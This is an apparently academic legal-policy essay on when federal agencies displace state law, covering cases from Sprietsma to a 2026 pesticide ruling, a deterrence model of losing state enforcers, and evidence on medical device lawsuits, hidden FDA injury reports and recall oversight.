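A federal agency does not displace state law merely by examining a risk, as *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) shows. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and died after the propeller struck her. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, which made the outboard motor, under Illinois law for selling it without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard, which regulates boat safety, had asked an advisory council to consider guards, and the council held hearings. In 1990 the Coast Guard decided not to require them because the accident data did not justify a rule and no guard suited every kind of boat.

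The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. It reasoned that the Coast Guard's decision not to require guards did not bar others from requiring them. The agency's reasons were consistent with leaving the matter to the states until it had something better to offer. The Court accepted that a federal decision not to regulate can displace state law when it amounts to an authoritative judgment that an activity should stay unregulated, but the Coast Guard had made no such judgment.

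The two car safety cases differ in a similar way. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the Department of Transportation gave carmakers a choice for a policy reason. As *Levine* later described it, the department wanted them to phase in a mix of devices, to encourage new technology and win public acceptance. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the seatbelt case, the department had let carmakers install only a lap belt in some rear seats, mostly because it doubted that a shoulder belt there was worth the cost. The Court held that this judgment did not bar the suit. Agencies weigh costs whenever they set a minimum standard, so treating such judgments as preemptive would make nearly every federal minimum a maximum as well.

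The agencies had studied the risk in all three cases, but state law was preempted only in *Geier*. In these cases the Court has required that the agency also have adopted a policy that the state's rule would defeat. The view that preemption should follow from an agency's examination of a risk therefore doesn't quite describe what the Court does.

This gives the states some protection against a weak regulator. The department adopted the airbag plan through a formal rulemaking and kept a record of the factors it had weighed. An agency with a handful of staff will produce few rules of that kind. It could still displace much state law with a few broad rules, and a court has no obvious way to object if the agency then fails to enforce them.

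### Pesticide labels and *Durnell*

The express preemption clause in pesticide law closely resembles the medical device clause. The pesticide clause bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, but it does not cover the sale or use of pesticides, which states may regulate more strictly than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does.

*Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) shows that an agency's limited resources can help leave state law in force even under a clause like this. Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's weedkiller had stunted their crops in a certain type of soil and that the label should have warned them. The EPA had not checked whether the product worked as advertised. It had complained in the 1970s that such checks took resources away from its work on health and the environment, and Congress let it drop them. The Supreme Court held that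 the farmers could sue to the extent that the state duty matched the federal ban on false or inadequate labels, and sent their warning claim back to the lower courts to decide whether the two matched.

The Court returned to the clause in June 2026, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used Roundup, a glyphosate-based weedkiller, for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The EPA had approved the label without one in 1974 and has repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classifies it as a probable carcinogen.

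The Court ruled for Monsanto, 7 to 2. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a manufacturer must use the EPA-approved label until the agency approves or orders a change. He reasoned that the approved label is therefore a federal requirement, and that a state duty to add a cancer warning differs from it. Kavanaugh treated *Riegel* as settling the matter, since FDA approval of a device has the same effect. He distinguished *Bates* because the EPA reviews safety claims when it registers a pesticide but had not reviewed whether Dow's product worked.

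Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, read the statute differently. Federal law bans the sale of a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, and Missouri law imposes the same duty, so she saw Durnell's suit as a parallel claim. Under the statute, registration is only initial evidence that a label complies and is no defense to a charge of violating the statute, so an approved label can still be unlawful. Jackson cited another Roundup product, whose label the EPA approved in 1999 without a warning that the container could leak. The EPA soon fined Monsanto for omitting the warning. She also denied that *Bates* depended on the EPA's failure to review effectiveness, which the Court had mentioned mainly to support an alternative argument.

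Durnell had raised the problem of an agency that falls behind the science. Kavanaugh answered by listing the EPA's powers and duties. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the agency can demand more data, and it must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition for a change and go to court if the EPA refuses. He added that the EPA "possesses ample resources to evaluate that information", but supported this by pointing to its power to consult scientific advisory panels. He cited no staff numbers, budget or backlog, whereas *Levine* had cited several outside reports on the FDA's shortages. The difference may not have mattered much, because on the majority's reading of the clause, an approved label binds the states even if the EPA is slow.

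The regulatory history of glyphosate supports that reading of *Durnell*. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's most recent decision on glyphosate's health risks, partly because the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion on cancer. *Durnell* mentions that ruling only in a citation. Because the label stayed in force, Monsanto still had to use it, and the claim failed.

The decision matters to many people. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and some 65,000 suits were pending in state courts. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects that some claims over defective design, negligent testing, fraud or broken warranties may continue despite the decision. A state can also still ban a pesticide, as Kavanaugh noted. Missouri could therefore forbid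 the sale of Roundup but could not make Monsanto pay for leaving out a cancer warning, which is an odd result. It is also much harder for a legislature to pass a ban than for a patient to bring a lawsuit.

The ruling's reach beyond pesticides is less clear. The Regulatory Review cautions against drawing any general view of preemption from a decision about one provision of one statute. That seems right for conflict preemption, which the majority did not need to consider. But Kavanaugh pointed out that several other statutes, including those on meat, eggs and cosmetics, have similar clauses. Companies in those industries will presumably cite *Durnell*.

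When a statute has an express preemption clause, a plaintiff therefore has little opportunity to argue that the agency is understaffed. The plaintiff can argue that the agency never reviewed the subject, which worked in *Lohr* and helped in *Bates*, but not that its review was poor or old. Conflict preemption gives the plaintiff more opportunity, because the company usually has to identify a specific federal decision that state law would contradict, and the agency has often made no such decision about a risk it neglected.

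### Agencies that lack the power to regulate

An agency may also try to displace state law in a field it has decided not to regulate. In 2018, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It reclassified broadband as a service over which it has much less authority, and it barred states from adopting rules like the ones it had repealed.

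In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down its ban on state rules, with one of the three judges dissenting on that point. The FCC had argued that it lacked the power to impose the old rules under its new classification of broadband. The majority reasoned that an agency without authority to regulate a subject also lacks authority to stop states from regulating it, unless Congress has separately given it that power. The FCC could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal law. California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and in 2022 another federal appeals court refused to block it.

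Congress can keep a field free of state rules, as it did with airfares in 1978. Under *Mozilla*, an agency cannot do this unless Congress has made a similar choice, which is why the FCC lost. The result does not depend on staffing, so an agency with thousands of staff but no legal authority would lose too.

These limits matter for the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which relies partly on federal agencies. A president can direct agencies to use the powers they have but cannot give them new ones. The Supremacy Clause covers "the Laws of the United States", and in *Albrecht* the Supreme Court repeated its earlier statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Durnell*, went further and questioned whether agency action can count as supreme law at all, though no other justice joined him.

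An agency would need two things to displace a state AI safety law: a statute giving it authority over the subject, and then a binding action under that authority. A policy statement declaring that state AI laws obstruct federal goals would closely resemble the FDA's 2006 preamble, which the Supreme Court gave no weight in *Levine*. If the agency decided to leave AI developers unregulated, *Sprietsma* would weigh against preemption, as would *Mozilla* if the agency had no power to regulate them. The government can also challenge state laws on constitutional grounds unrelated to preemption, such as a claim that they burden interstate commerce, but these cases don't settle whether such a claim would succeed.

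A statute passed by Congress would remove most of these obstacles, and its wording would determine how far a state could still rely on the agency's failings. If the statute barred only state requirements that differ from federal requirements for AI models, a state could argue, as in Lohr, that the agency had set no requirement on the subject. If it barred any state law regulating the safety of AI models, the state would lose that argument too, even if the agency had never written a rule or hired anyone to enforce one.

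## Regulatory capacity and the loss of one enforcer

Courts rarely ask whether a federal agency has the staff to replace the states, so Congress has to ask before it passes a preemptive statute. Congress needs a way to judge what the agency can do and an estimate of how much enforcement will be lost when the states stop enforcing, and it can't get either from a headcount.

### What counts as capacity

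Regulatory capacity means an agency's staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access to information, measured against its workload. In *Capacity in regulation*, Lodge and Mennicken (2017) give a similar list and add that funding must be stable as well as sufficient. They also divide capacity by task: analyzing trends, running the regulatory process, monitoring and enforcing, and coordinating with other bodies. An agency can be good at only some of these. For example, a center that tests AI models but cannot punish anyone may have plenty of analytical capacity but almost no capacity to enforce.

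Three hypothetical agencies each oversee the same ten companies. The first has 400 employees but cannot issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). It sees only what the companies choose to show it, so a company can hide a failed safety test. The second has 15 engineers who have a legal right to read every test record and incident log. They will probably find more than the first agency's 400 employees do, although they could not keep up with a thousand companies. The third has 400 employees, subpoenas and full access to records, but the White House has told it not to bring cases.

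The agency under White House orders can enforce the law but is unwilling to. *Forbearance* (Holland 2016) defines forbearance as intentional and revocable nonenforcement, and proposes ways to tell politicians who can't enforce a law from those who won't. It mainly covers developing countries, but the problem exists in the United States too. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* (Sant'Ambrogio 2018) argues that presidents increasingly use their control over enforcement to roll back laws they cannot get Congress to repeal. More money would help the 15 engineers but would not make the agency under orders enforce the law, which is a reason to keep state enforcers even when the federal agency is well staffed.

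In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) treats an agency's capacity and its autonomy, or independence, as separate dimensions. An agency is autonomous when its political superiors give it few and general instructions. An agency with too little autonomy cannot use its judgment, and one with too much starts setting its own goals. Independence is no substitute for capacity, because skilled staff can make good use of more autonomy than unskilled staff can.

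Budgets and legal powers can also be misleading measures of regulatory capacity. Lodge and Mennicken note that regulators with similar statutory powers have performed quite differently. Fukuyama cites a poor, under-resourced state in northeastern Brazil that governed very well. He argues for measuring capacity agency by agency, because national averages hide both the best and the worst offices. He also points out that two governments with equal capacity can get different results if one faces a society better organized to resist it. A team that copes well with small manufacturers may struggle against companies with large legal departments.

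### What a firm expects to pay

Capacity matters to a company mainly because it affects the chance of punishment. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People do it if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. For a firm deciding whether to break a safety rule, the expected cost is:

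expected penalty = probability of detection × penalty

"Detection" here has to include punishment. If an agency discovers a violation but has no lawyers to pursue it, the firm pays nothing.

The formula can also be used to set the penalty. If the probability of detection is fixed, the ideal fine is the harm divided by that probability, according to *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economic theory (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008). If a violation does $1 million of harm and the agency catches a quarter of violators, the fine should be $4 million. The expected penalty is then $1 million, so a firm will break the rule only if it gains more than the harm it does.

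This reasoning can be used to argue for thin staffing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, raising the punishment by some percentage makes up for an equal percentage cut in the probability of conviction. Inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it. So the cheapest policy would be to employ very few enforcers and impose enormous fines on the violators they catch.

There are several reasons not to go that far. A firm can't pay more than it owns. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people think very high penalties for minor violations are unfair. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. Offenders may also care more about the odds of being punished than about the size of the penalty. Becker cites early studies of seven felonies, including robbery and burglary, in which the probability of conviction usually had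 the larger effect, though companies may behave differently.

### Adding a second enforcer

Now suppose that a federal agency and the states can both punish the same violation. Call the probability that the federal agency detects it *f* and the probability that the states do *s*. If the two work independently, the violation escapes only when both miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). The probability that at least one of them detects it is therefore:

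1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the federal regulator detects a violation with probability *f* = 0.10 and the state enforcer with probability *s* = 0.30. Both miss it with probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, so the chance of detection is 0.37. If Congress preempts the states, that chance falls to 0.10. With a penalty of $10 million, the expected penalty drops from $3.7 million to $1 million, or by about 73%. A firm that would gain $2 million from the violation would expect to lose money by committing it before preemption but to profit afterward.

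To restore the old expected penalty, the federal agency would have to raise its detection rate from 10% to 37%, or Congress would have to multiply the penalty by 3.7, to $37 million. Hiring takes time, and Polinsky and Shavell warn that firms may be slow to notice when enforcement increases. Firms would notice a preemptive statute at once, because their lawyers would probably have followed the bill.

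The states' contribution in this example is 0.27 rather than 0.30, because they add something only in the 90% of cases that the federal agency misses. In general, their contribution is *s*(1 − *f*), which shrinks as the federal agency improves. If the federal agency detected 60% of violations by itself, losing the same states would cut the expected penalty by only 17%. State enforcement adds the most when the federal agency is weak, which is the basic reason to worry about preemption when the federal regulator is thinly staffed.

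The lower expected penalty would also affect how much companies report about themselves. Polinsky and Shavell show that a regulator can induce a firm to confess by fining it slightly less than the expected penalty. In the example, a firm would come forward for any fine under $3.7 million while both enforcers were active, but only for a fine under $1 million once the states could no longer enforce. A federal agency that relies on companies to report incidents might therefore receive fewer reports after preemption, even if the duty to report stayed the same.

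Each state can count as a separate enforcer. If three states each had an independent 30% chance of detecting the violation, they and the federal agency together would detect it about 69% of the time. Engineers use the same arithmetic for backup parts. The political scientist Martin Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), applied it to government and argued that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" produce "geometric increases in reliability". But Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) caution that this calculation assumes the parts fail independently, which they rarely do. Two parts under the same strain may break together, though a backup still generally lowers the risk of failure.

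### Changing the assumptions

The 73% figure depends heavily on what the states and the federal agency do, as these variations show.

| Assumption | Detection with the states | Detection after preemption | Change in expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcers work independently | 37% | 10% | −73% |
| The states would also catch everything the federal agency catches | 30% | 10% | −67% |
| The states catch only what the federal agency catches anyway | 10% | 10% | none |
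| The states never enforce | 10% | 10% | none |
| The federal agency works harder once it is alone | 37% | 25% | −32% |
| The federal agency loses leads that came from the states | 37% | 6% | −84% |

Whether state and federal detection are independent matters less than one might expect when the states are the stronger enforcer. Even if the states would have caught every violation that the federal agency catches, preemption would still reduce the expected penalty by two-thirds. There would be no loss only if the states caught no violations that the federal agency misses.

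Enforcers sometimes uncover no new misconduct themselves. *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman, 2020) describes enforcers who join or copy a case after someone else has paid for the investigation. In 2015, Deutsche Bank agreed to pay federal, New York and British authorities more than $2.5 billion for manipulating a benchmark interest rate. Forty-five state attorneys general reached their own settlement with the bank two years later, and private plaintiffs settled a year after that. These later settlements increased the total the bank paid, but the misconduct was already public. Dishman also cites evidence from *State Enforcement of National Policy* (Rose, 2013) that states rely on the work of federal enforcers and of other states in securities cases against public companies.

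That evidence comes from a field with an active federal enforcer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If a federal agency brings almost no cases, states have little to copy, so their cases are more likely to be original. The overlap objection is therefore probably weaker for a thinly staffed agency than for the SEC.

A second enforcer also adds more when it differs from the first. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (Clopton 2016) argues that overlap between government agencies and private plaintiffs can reduce errors, add resources and pool information if the enforcers are diverse. The same reasoning applies to the states. Most state attorneys general answer to voters, while the heads of federal agencies answer to the president, so political pressure on one need not affect the other. Dishman considers attorneys general less vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to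 serve the industry it oversees, but adds that lobbyists are courting them more as they grow more prominent. Shared information is a bigger problem, because if federal and state officials both rely on a company's own reports about itself, one false report can mislead both.

If a state never enforces its AI safety law, preempting that law removes no enforcement, so the first premise fails. A law that nobody has enforced yet may still have some effect, because firms respond to the chance of punishment as they perceive it. A new state law could make them more careful until they learn that nobody is checking, though this probably wouldn't last many years without an enforcement case.

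Supporters of a single regulator can also argue that the federal agency does less because the states are active. Dishman explains that if every enforcer expects someone else to pay for the investigation, nobody may investigate. Giving one agency sole responsibility could then increase enforcement. In the table, the federal agency responds to preemption by raising its detection rate from 10% to 25%, but the expected penalty still falls by a third. The rate would have to reach 37% to keep the penalty from falling. An agency with idle investigators might manage that, but one whose few employees are already busy could not, even with sole responsibility.

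Preemption can also lower the federal detection rate by blocking state actions that federal enforcers would have followed. According to Dishman, federal enforcers sometimes follow the states because industry influence, slow procedures or politics have kept them from acting sooner. Which effect is larger in a given industry is an empirical question.

### When less enforcement would be an improvement

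Deterrence can be excessive. Suppose the violation does $1.5 million of harm and the penalty is still $10 million. With both enforcers active, the expected penalty is $3.7 million, more than twice the harm. Firms may then spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth, or drop a useful product. Without the states, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is much closer to the harm and may be about right. Polinsky and Shavell favor an expected fine somewhat below the harm because catching the last few violators costs more than it saves.

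Mistakes also make overlapping enforcement less attractive. Punishing a firm that obeyed the rule weakens deterrence because it reduces the benefit of obeying. If officials wrongly clear 10% of the violators they investigate and wrongly punish 10% of the compliant firms they investigate, the deterrent effect falls by a fifth. A state office without technical staff could therefore bring many cases but deter less than people would expect from its record.

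Congress could address excessive deterrence by lowering the penalty to about $4 million and keeping both enforcers. This is difficult when each enforcer acts under its own law. Dishman describes a ratchet, in which an agency that thinks a modest penalty is enough cannot stop the others from seeking more. A state attorney general who wins a large settlement from an out-of-state company gets credit at home, while other states bear much of the harm if the company becomes too cautious.

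Rose (2010), in *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence*, concludes that for these reasons the American system of many enforcers probably does not make sense as a way to deter securities fraud. Rose would give a federal agency such as the SEC exclusive authority over national cases, and doubts that more research will ever settle the question. This is a serious argument for preemption, but the proposal also requires Congress to reform the agency's incentives so that it does not enforce too little. A statute that displaced the states without changing the federal office would adopt only the part of the proposal that reduces enforcement.

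### Beyond the expected penalty

The two-enforcer formula assumes that the rules exist and are worth enforcing. If a state rule is useless, detecting 37% of violations is no better than detecting 10%, and may be worse because compliance costs money. A good federal rule with weak enforcement could protect people better than a bad state rule with strong enforcement. If a statute removes a state duty without creating a federal one, the federal agency has no violations to detect.

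A fine paid to the Treasury also doesn't compensate the people a company injured, even though it gives the company as much reason to be careful as paying them the same amount would. Private suits also draw on what victims know. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that lawsuits work well when victims can identify who hurt them, and that public investigators are needed when they can't. A patient with a broken pacemaker lead knows who made it. Someone who loses money to a scam written with AI may never learn which company's model the scammer used, so an investigator would help that person more than a right to sue would.

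When one state requires something new, other states can also see what it costs and whether it works before copying it. Congress could study California's device law before it passed the 1976 act. A single national rule ends such comparisons within the country and spreads any mistake in the rule to every state. A small agency may take years to notice and correct it.

Deterrence is weakest when a harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $20 billion is considering an unsafe product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected payment would be only $20 million even if it were certain to be held liable for a disaster. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million to make the product safe.

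Polinsky and Shavell describe the alternative of punishing the dangerous act whether or not harm follows. If inspectors were certain to discover the unsafe product, a fine of $500 million would be enough. If they discovered it 37% of the time, the fine would have to be about $1.35 billion, and at 10% it would have to be $5 billion. The company could pay any of these fines. But to punish a dangerous act before any disaster, regulators must be able to recognize it, which requires expertise and access to the company's records.

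Even a well-designed fine may not prevent an irreversible harm, because a company may miscalculate or decide to take the risk. Regulators can instead stop the activity, for example by withdrawing a company's right to operate, but only if they learn of the danger in time. For such harms, preempting a state's power to inspect companies or demand incident reports could therefore do more damage than preempting its power to fine them.

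## What device makers did once lawsuits were barred

Researchers can use *Riegel* to test the fourth premise, that companies behave differently when enforcement declines. The 2008 ruling protected the makers of devices with premarket approval (PMA) from most injury lawsuits, but left the makers of devices with 510(k) clearance exposed. If lawsuits had been influencing companies' decisions, their decisions about PMA devices should have changed after 2008.

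The two main studies of the ruling measure the effects of barring lawsuits. They don't cover the loss of state agencies, because Congress had displaced the state approval programs 32 years earlier. A state that lost its inspectors or its right to demand reports might see quite different results.

### More approvals in high-risk categories

Immunity from lawsuits is worth more to the maker of a device that often injures people than to the maker of one that rarely does. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) therefore looked for a response to *Riegel* by comparing FDA approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to those in the low-risk ones. If the makers of low-risk devices also responded, this comparison understates the total effect, because it measures only the difference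 between the groups.

Gentry and McMichael wanted to know how manufacturers responded, but their result concerns approvals, not applications. Approvals could also have risen because the FDA accepted a larger share of the high-risk applications it received, even if companies did nothing differently. The FDA would have had to become more lenient toward high-risk devices in particular at about the time of the ruling, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

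If companies did submit more high-risk devices, they may have been bringing riskier products to market because they no longer expected to pay for the injuries. A company might have shelved a promising but dangerous implant in 2006 because lawsuits would have consumed the profit, then revived it in 2009. The deterrence formula predicts this behavior, which isn't necessarily bad for patients. The FDA still had to find that the implant's probable benefits outweighed its probable harms, and patients with few alternatives might want it.

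Immunity may instead have led companies to put risky devices through the stricter review. A company that could plausibly seek 510(k) clearance used to have little reason to choose PMA, which costs far more. After *Riegel*, PMA came with protection from lawsuits, and a company that expected many of them might find that worth the expense. In that case, the devices would have reached patients anyway, and because of the ruling, patients would have gotten better-tested devices but lost the right to sue over their design.

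The 510(k) figures could help separate these explanations, since the rise in approvals fits both. If companies moved projects from the short review to the long one, clearances of similar devices should have fallen as approvals rose. If companies revived products they would otherwise have dropped, clearances should have stayed about the same. In either case companies responded to the change in liability, which supports part of the fourth premise, but only the first explanation suggests that they became more willing to risk injuring people.

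Doctors seem to have responded too. Gentry and McMichael found that physicians changed how they treated patients with devices, which they read as a sign that liability had shifted from manufacturers to physicians. A patient who can't sue the maker of an implant may still sue the surgeon who chose it, so some of the deterrence may have moved to doctors instead of disappearing. But unlike the manufacturer, a surgeon can't redesign a badly designed device, only avoid it or use it more carefully.

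### Fewer lawsuits and the effect on new products

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024; published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. For each company, product category and year, they recorded whether the company applied to the FDA to sell a new product and whether it was defending a mass lawsuit.

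Galasso and Luo counted multidistrict litigation, a procedure that gathers federal lawsuits over the same product before one judge. This captures most device liability suits. In 2018 people filed about 34,000 federal product liability suits against device companies, 97% of which ended up in multidistrict litigation. Galasso and Luo estimate that state courts received only about 525 device suits that year.

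The study first checked whether *Riegel* had reduced litigation at all. It might not have, because patients' lawyers looked for ways around the ruling, such as alleging manufacturing defects instead of bad designs. The study compared PMA devices with the 510(k) devices that had the most reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. After 2008, the chance that a company was in active litigation over a given device category in a given year fell by 3.1 percentage points for PMA devices relative to these 510(k) devices, with a confidence interval of about 0.7 to 5.5 points.

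The fall in suits over PMA devices is relative to suits over 510(k) devices, so part of it may reflect a rise in 510(k) suits that PMA devices did not share. Observers described a dramatic increase in mass product liability filings in the years after the ruling. Avoiding an increase lowers PMA device makers' expected penalty, just as a drop in suits would.

Galasso and Luo also found that companies introduced fewer new products during litigation. In categories where a company faced litigation at some point, it applied to sell a new product in 37% of the years without an active case. The rate was about 15 percentage points lower during litigation, a drop of roughly 40%. A typical case lasted about seven years. Competitors in the same category also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was half as large.

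Part of the reason is that a safer design can hurt a company in court. If a company thickens the insulation on a heart lead while patients are suing over the thinner version, their lawyers may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. Defense lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case. Companies returned to their earlier rate of introducing new products only around the second year after litigation ended. This delay is a drawback of lawsuits, since patients may wait years for the improvement that the lawsuits ought to encourage.

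The finding gives some support to Justice Scalia's concern about patients who go without new devices. But the slowdown did not spread to other categories, and companies did not patent less. Galasso and Luo also distinguish the effect of being sued from the effect of expecting to be sued. They cite two earlier studies in which greater liability was associated with more research or patenting. In one, their own 2017 study, device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that did not.

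After 2008, litigation was no longer clearly linked to fewer new PMA devices, but the estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error includes a decline as large as the one before 2008, so the link may not have disappeared. If it did, Galasso and Luo suggest a sensible explanation: the surviving suits were mostly about manufacturing errors, which have less bearing on new designs.

The study also uses *Riegel* as a natural experiment. The ruling reduced lawsuits over PMA devices for reasons unrelated to any company's plans, so if new PMA products increased at the same time, the fall in lawsuits might be the cause. The resulting estimate cannot be literally correct, because it implies that litigation lowers the probability of a new product by 141 percentage points, though the direction could still be right. The method works only if *Riegel* affected new products solely through the lawsuits patients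 actually brought. Gentry and McMichael's results suggest that the ruling also encouraged new products by making companies less afraid of future lawsuits, which would inflate the estimate.

A more general reason for caution about these numbers is that only 16 of the 45 companies, and 28 of the 2,089 product categories, ever faced this kind of litigation. Although the data set has 86,741 observations, most of its evidence about lawsuits comes from a few large disputes.

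### Signs that lawsuits made devices safer

The best measure of a device's safety would be the number of injuries per patient who used it. Galasso and Luo could not calculate this rate because no usage data cover their devices over the whole period. Commercial sales records typically cover only some devices, and only for five to seven years.

The researchers counted reports to the FDA. Devices introduced during litigation later had fewer reports of all kinds than devices introduced before it, and fewer reports of injury or death. Serious events also made up a smaller share of the total. All three measures were lower still for devices introduced after the litigation ended.

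Because usage data are missing, a drop in injury reports doesn't show that devices became safer. Suppose 1,000 patients receive an old implant and 50 are injured, while 400 receive its replacement and 20 are injured. Reports fall by 60%, but the risk is still 5%. This could easily happen if doctors used that type of implant less because of a lawsuit. The share of reports that involve serious events depends less on the number of patients, but it can fall simply because people report more minor malfunctions. Doctors may also have stopped using such devices on their sickest patients, who are the most likely to be harmed.

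Patents offer a check that doesn't depend on device usage. The 45 companies filed about 114,000 device patents, and Galasso and Luo classified 6.6% of them as safety-related because the title or abstract contained words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" or "failure". During litigation, companies were more likely to file safety-related patents, and these made up a larger share of their patents. Both measures fell back after the litigation ended. Keyword searches are crude, but their errors are largely unrelated to those in injury reports, so the agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring.

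Neither study directly measures harm to patients caused by *Riegel*. The safety results compare devices before, during and after litigation, not PMA devices before and after 2008. It is reasonable to infer that the ruling reduced the pressure to make PMA devices safer and that some patients were injured as a result, but neither study tested this, and a proper test would need the same missing usage data. The loss of compensation is more certain, because the ruling bars most claims over a device's design whether or not the device became more dangerous.

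### Millions of hidden injury reports

The loss of lawsuits would matter less if the FDA had taken over their role. Lawsuits can expose defects that appear after approval. The FDA's closest substitutes are monitoring injury reports, conducting inspections and overseeing recalls.

The FDA was struggling to monitor devices well before 2008. Rules dating from 1984 required manufacturers to report each incident separately. By the 1990s thousands of reports were arriving every month, and about 15 staff members reviewed them, according to a former FDA official whom Galasso and Luo quote. The FDA reduced the workload by letting some manufacturers send quarterly summaries instead.

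The FDA told makers of devices in 12 product categories about its Alternative Summary Reporting program in 1997, and the first reports arrived in late 1999. By June 2019, when the FDA ended the program, it had expanded to 102 categories and taken in 5.8 million reports. The agency kept the reports out of public view until Kaiser Health News exposed the program in March 2019. A former FDA commissioner had not known the program existed. The FDA said the summaries' format was incompatible with its public database.

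The public database received 8.2 million reports over the same period, so the public could not see about 41% of all reports. The program's categories were also more likely than others to contain implants and Class III devices.

Manufacturers don't appear to have used the program mainly to hide serious incidents. The FDA's guidelines excluded deaths and some serious injuries, and companies filed fewer summary reports where they had more serious events. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they used it to save work. Even so, 39% of the hidden reports involved an injury or death.

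Companies were more likely to face litigation when the public database held more reports about their devices, but additional hidden reports made no difference. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the database for possible cases, so they could not pursue patterns of injuries that appeared only in hidden reports. A staffing problem at the FDA therefore weakened enforcement under state law too, including for 510(k) devices that *Riegel* left open to lawsuits. The two enforcers were not independent, because plaintiffs' lawyers needed information that the FDA had collected but not released.

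The *Riegel* ruling and the program were both in effect for 11 years. During that time, some patients with high-risk devices had lost most of their right to sue, and the FDA was withholding many of the injury reports about those devices. *Riegel* did not cause the program, which began nine years before the ruling.

### Recalls without enough staff to check them

*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in about 4%. The FDA ordered none of them. In 1990, Congress gave the FDA the power to order device recalls. The agency has used that power four times, and not since 1992.

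A company that expects an FDA order may act first, so these numbers don't prove that the agency is weak. In 2022 the FDA warned doctors that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, and two days later the manufacturer issued a safety notice. But the agency can apply pressure only when it knows about a problem. In 2023 an FDA investigator discovered that a company's warming blankets had burned patients and that the company had failed to report the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company started a recall that December.

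Once a recall is under way, the FDA is supposed to check that it works. Officials told GAO that they often lacked the staff to read manufacturers' progress reports, or to visit hospitals and other customers to check that they had received and followed the recall notice. Officials concentrated on the most serious recalls and on the early stages of the process. The agency did get faster at those stages, cutting the average time to classify the most serious recalls from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024.

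The FDA often fell behind in the later stages of recalls. It aims to close a recall within three months after the manufacturer finishes its work, but missed that target for 74% of the recalls it closed. The most serious recalls took an average of 263 business days, or about a year.

Closing a recall late is not always dangerous, because the manufacturer may have fixed the problem long before. Trade groups complained to GAO that an open recall could lead patients to avoid a device that is now safe. The skipped checks are more worrying, because without them the FDA depends heavily on the manufacturer's own account of whether hospitals have stopped using the defective devices.

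More legal power would help the FDA only to a degree. The agency can't make a company change its plan for a voluntary recall, even when officials think the company should contact patients as well as their doctors. It could order a recall instead, but the procedure includes an opportunity for a hearing and takes a lot of staff time. Officials told GAO that without enough resources they might not be able to use new powers.

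GAO has kept the FDA's oversight of medical products on its list of high-risk government programs since 2009, the year after *Riegel*, partly because of staffing. Critics of the third premise would expect federal capacity to catch up, and the listing is some evidence against that, but it doesn't show whether the FDA added device staff in response to the ruling.

### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

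In late 2024 the FDA's inspections office began hiring three more people to work on recalls and arranged for a contractor to help them. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the office also lost the contract. The FDA had also finished a workforce plan through 2027, but in early 2025 its officials told GAO they considered it obsolete.

Much larger cuts followed. The FDA lost more than 4,400 people, or about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. That figure covers the whole agency, including people who worked on food, drugs and tobacco. The device center's own staff count would be more useful, but the Department of Health and Human Services did not provide it when MedTech Dive asked, and the center left it out of its 2025 annual report. The inspections office lost about 170 people, and only three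 of its eight directors and deputy directors for medical products remained.

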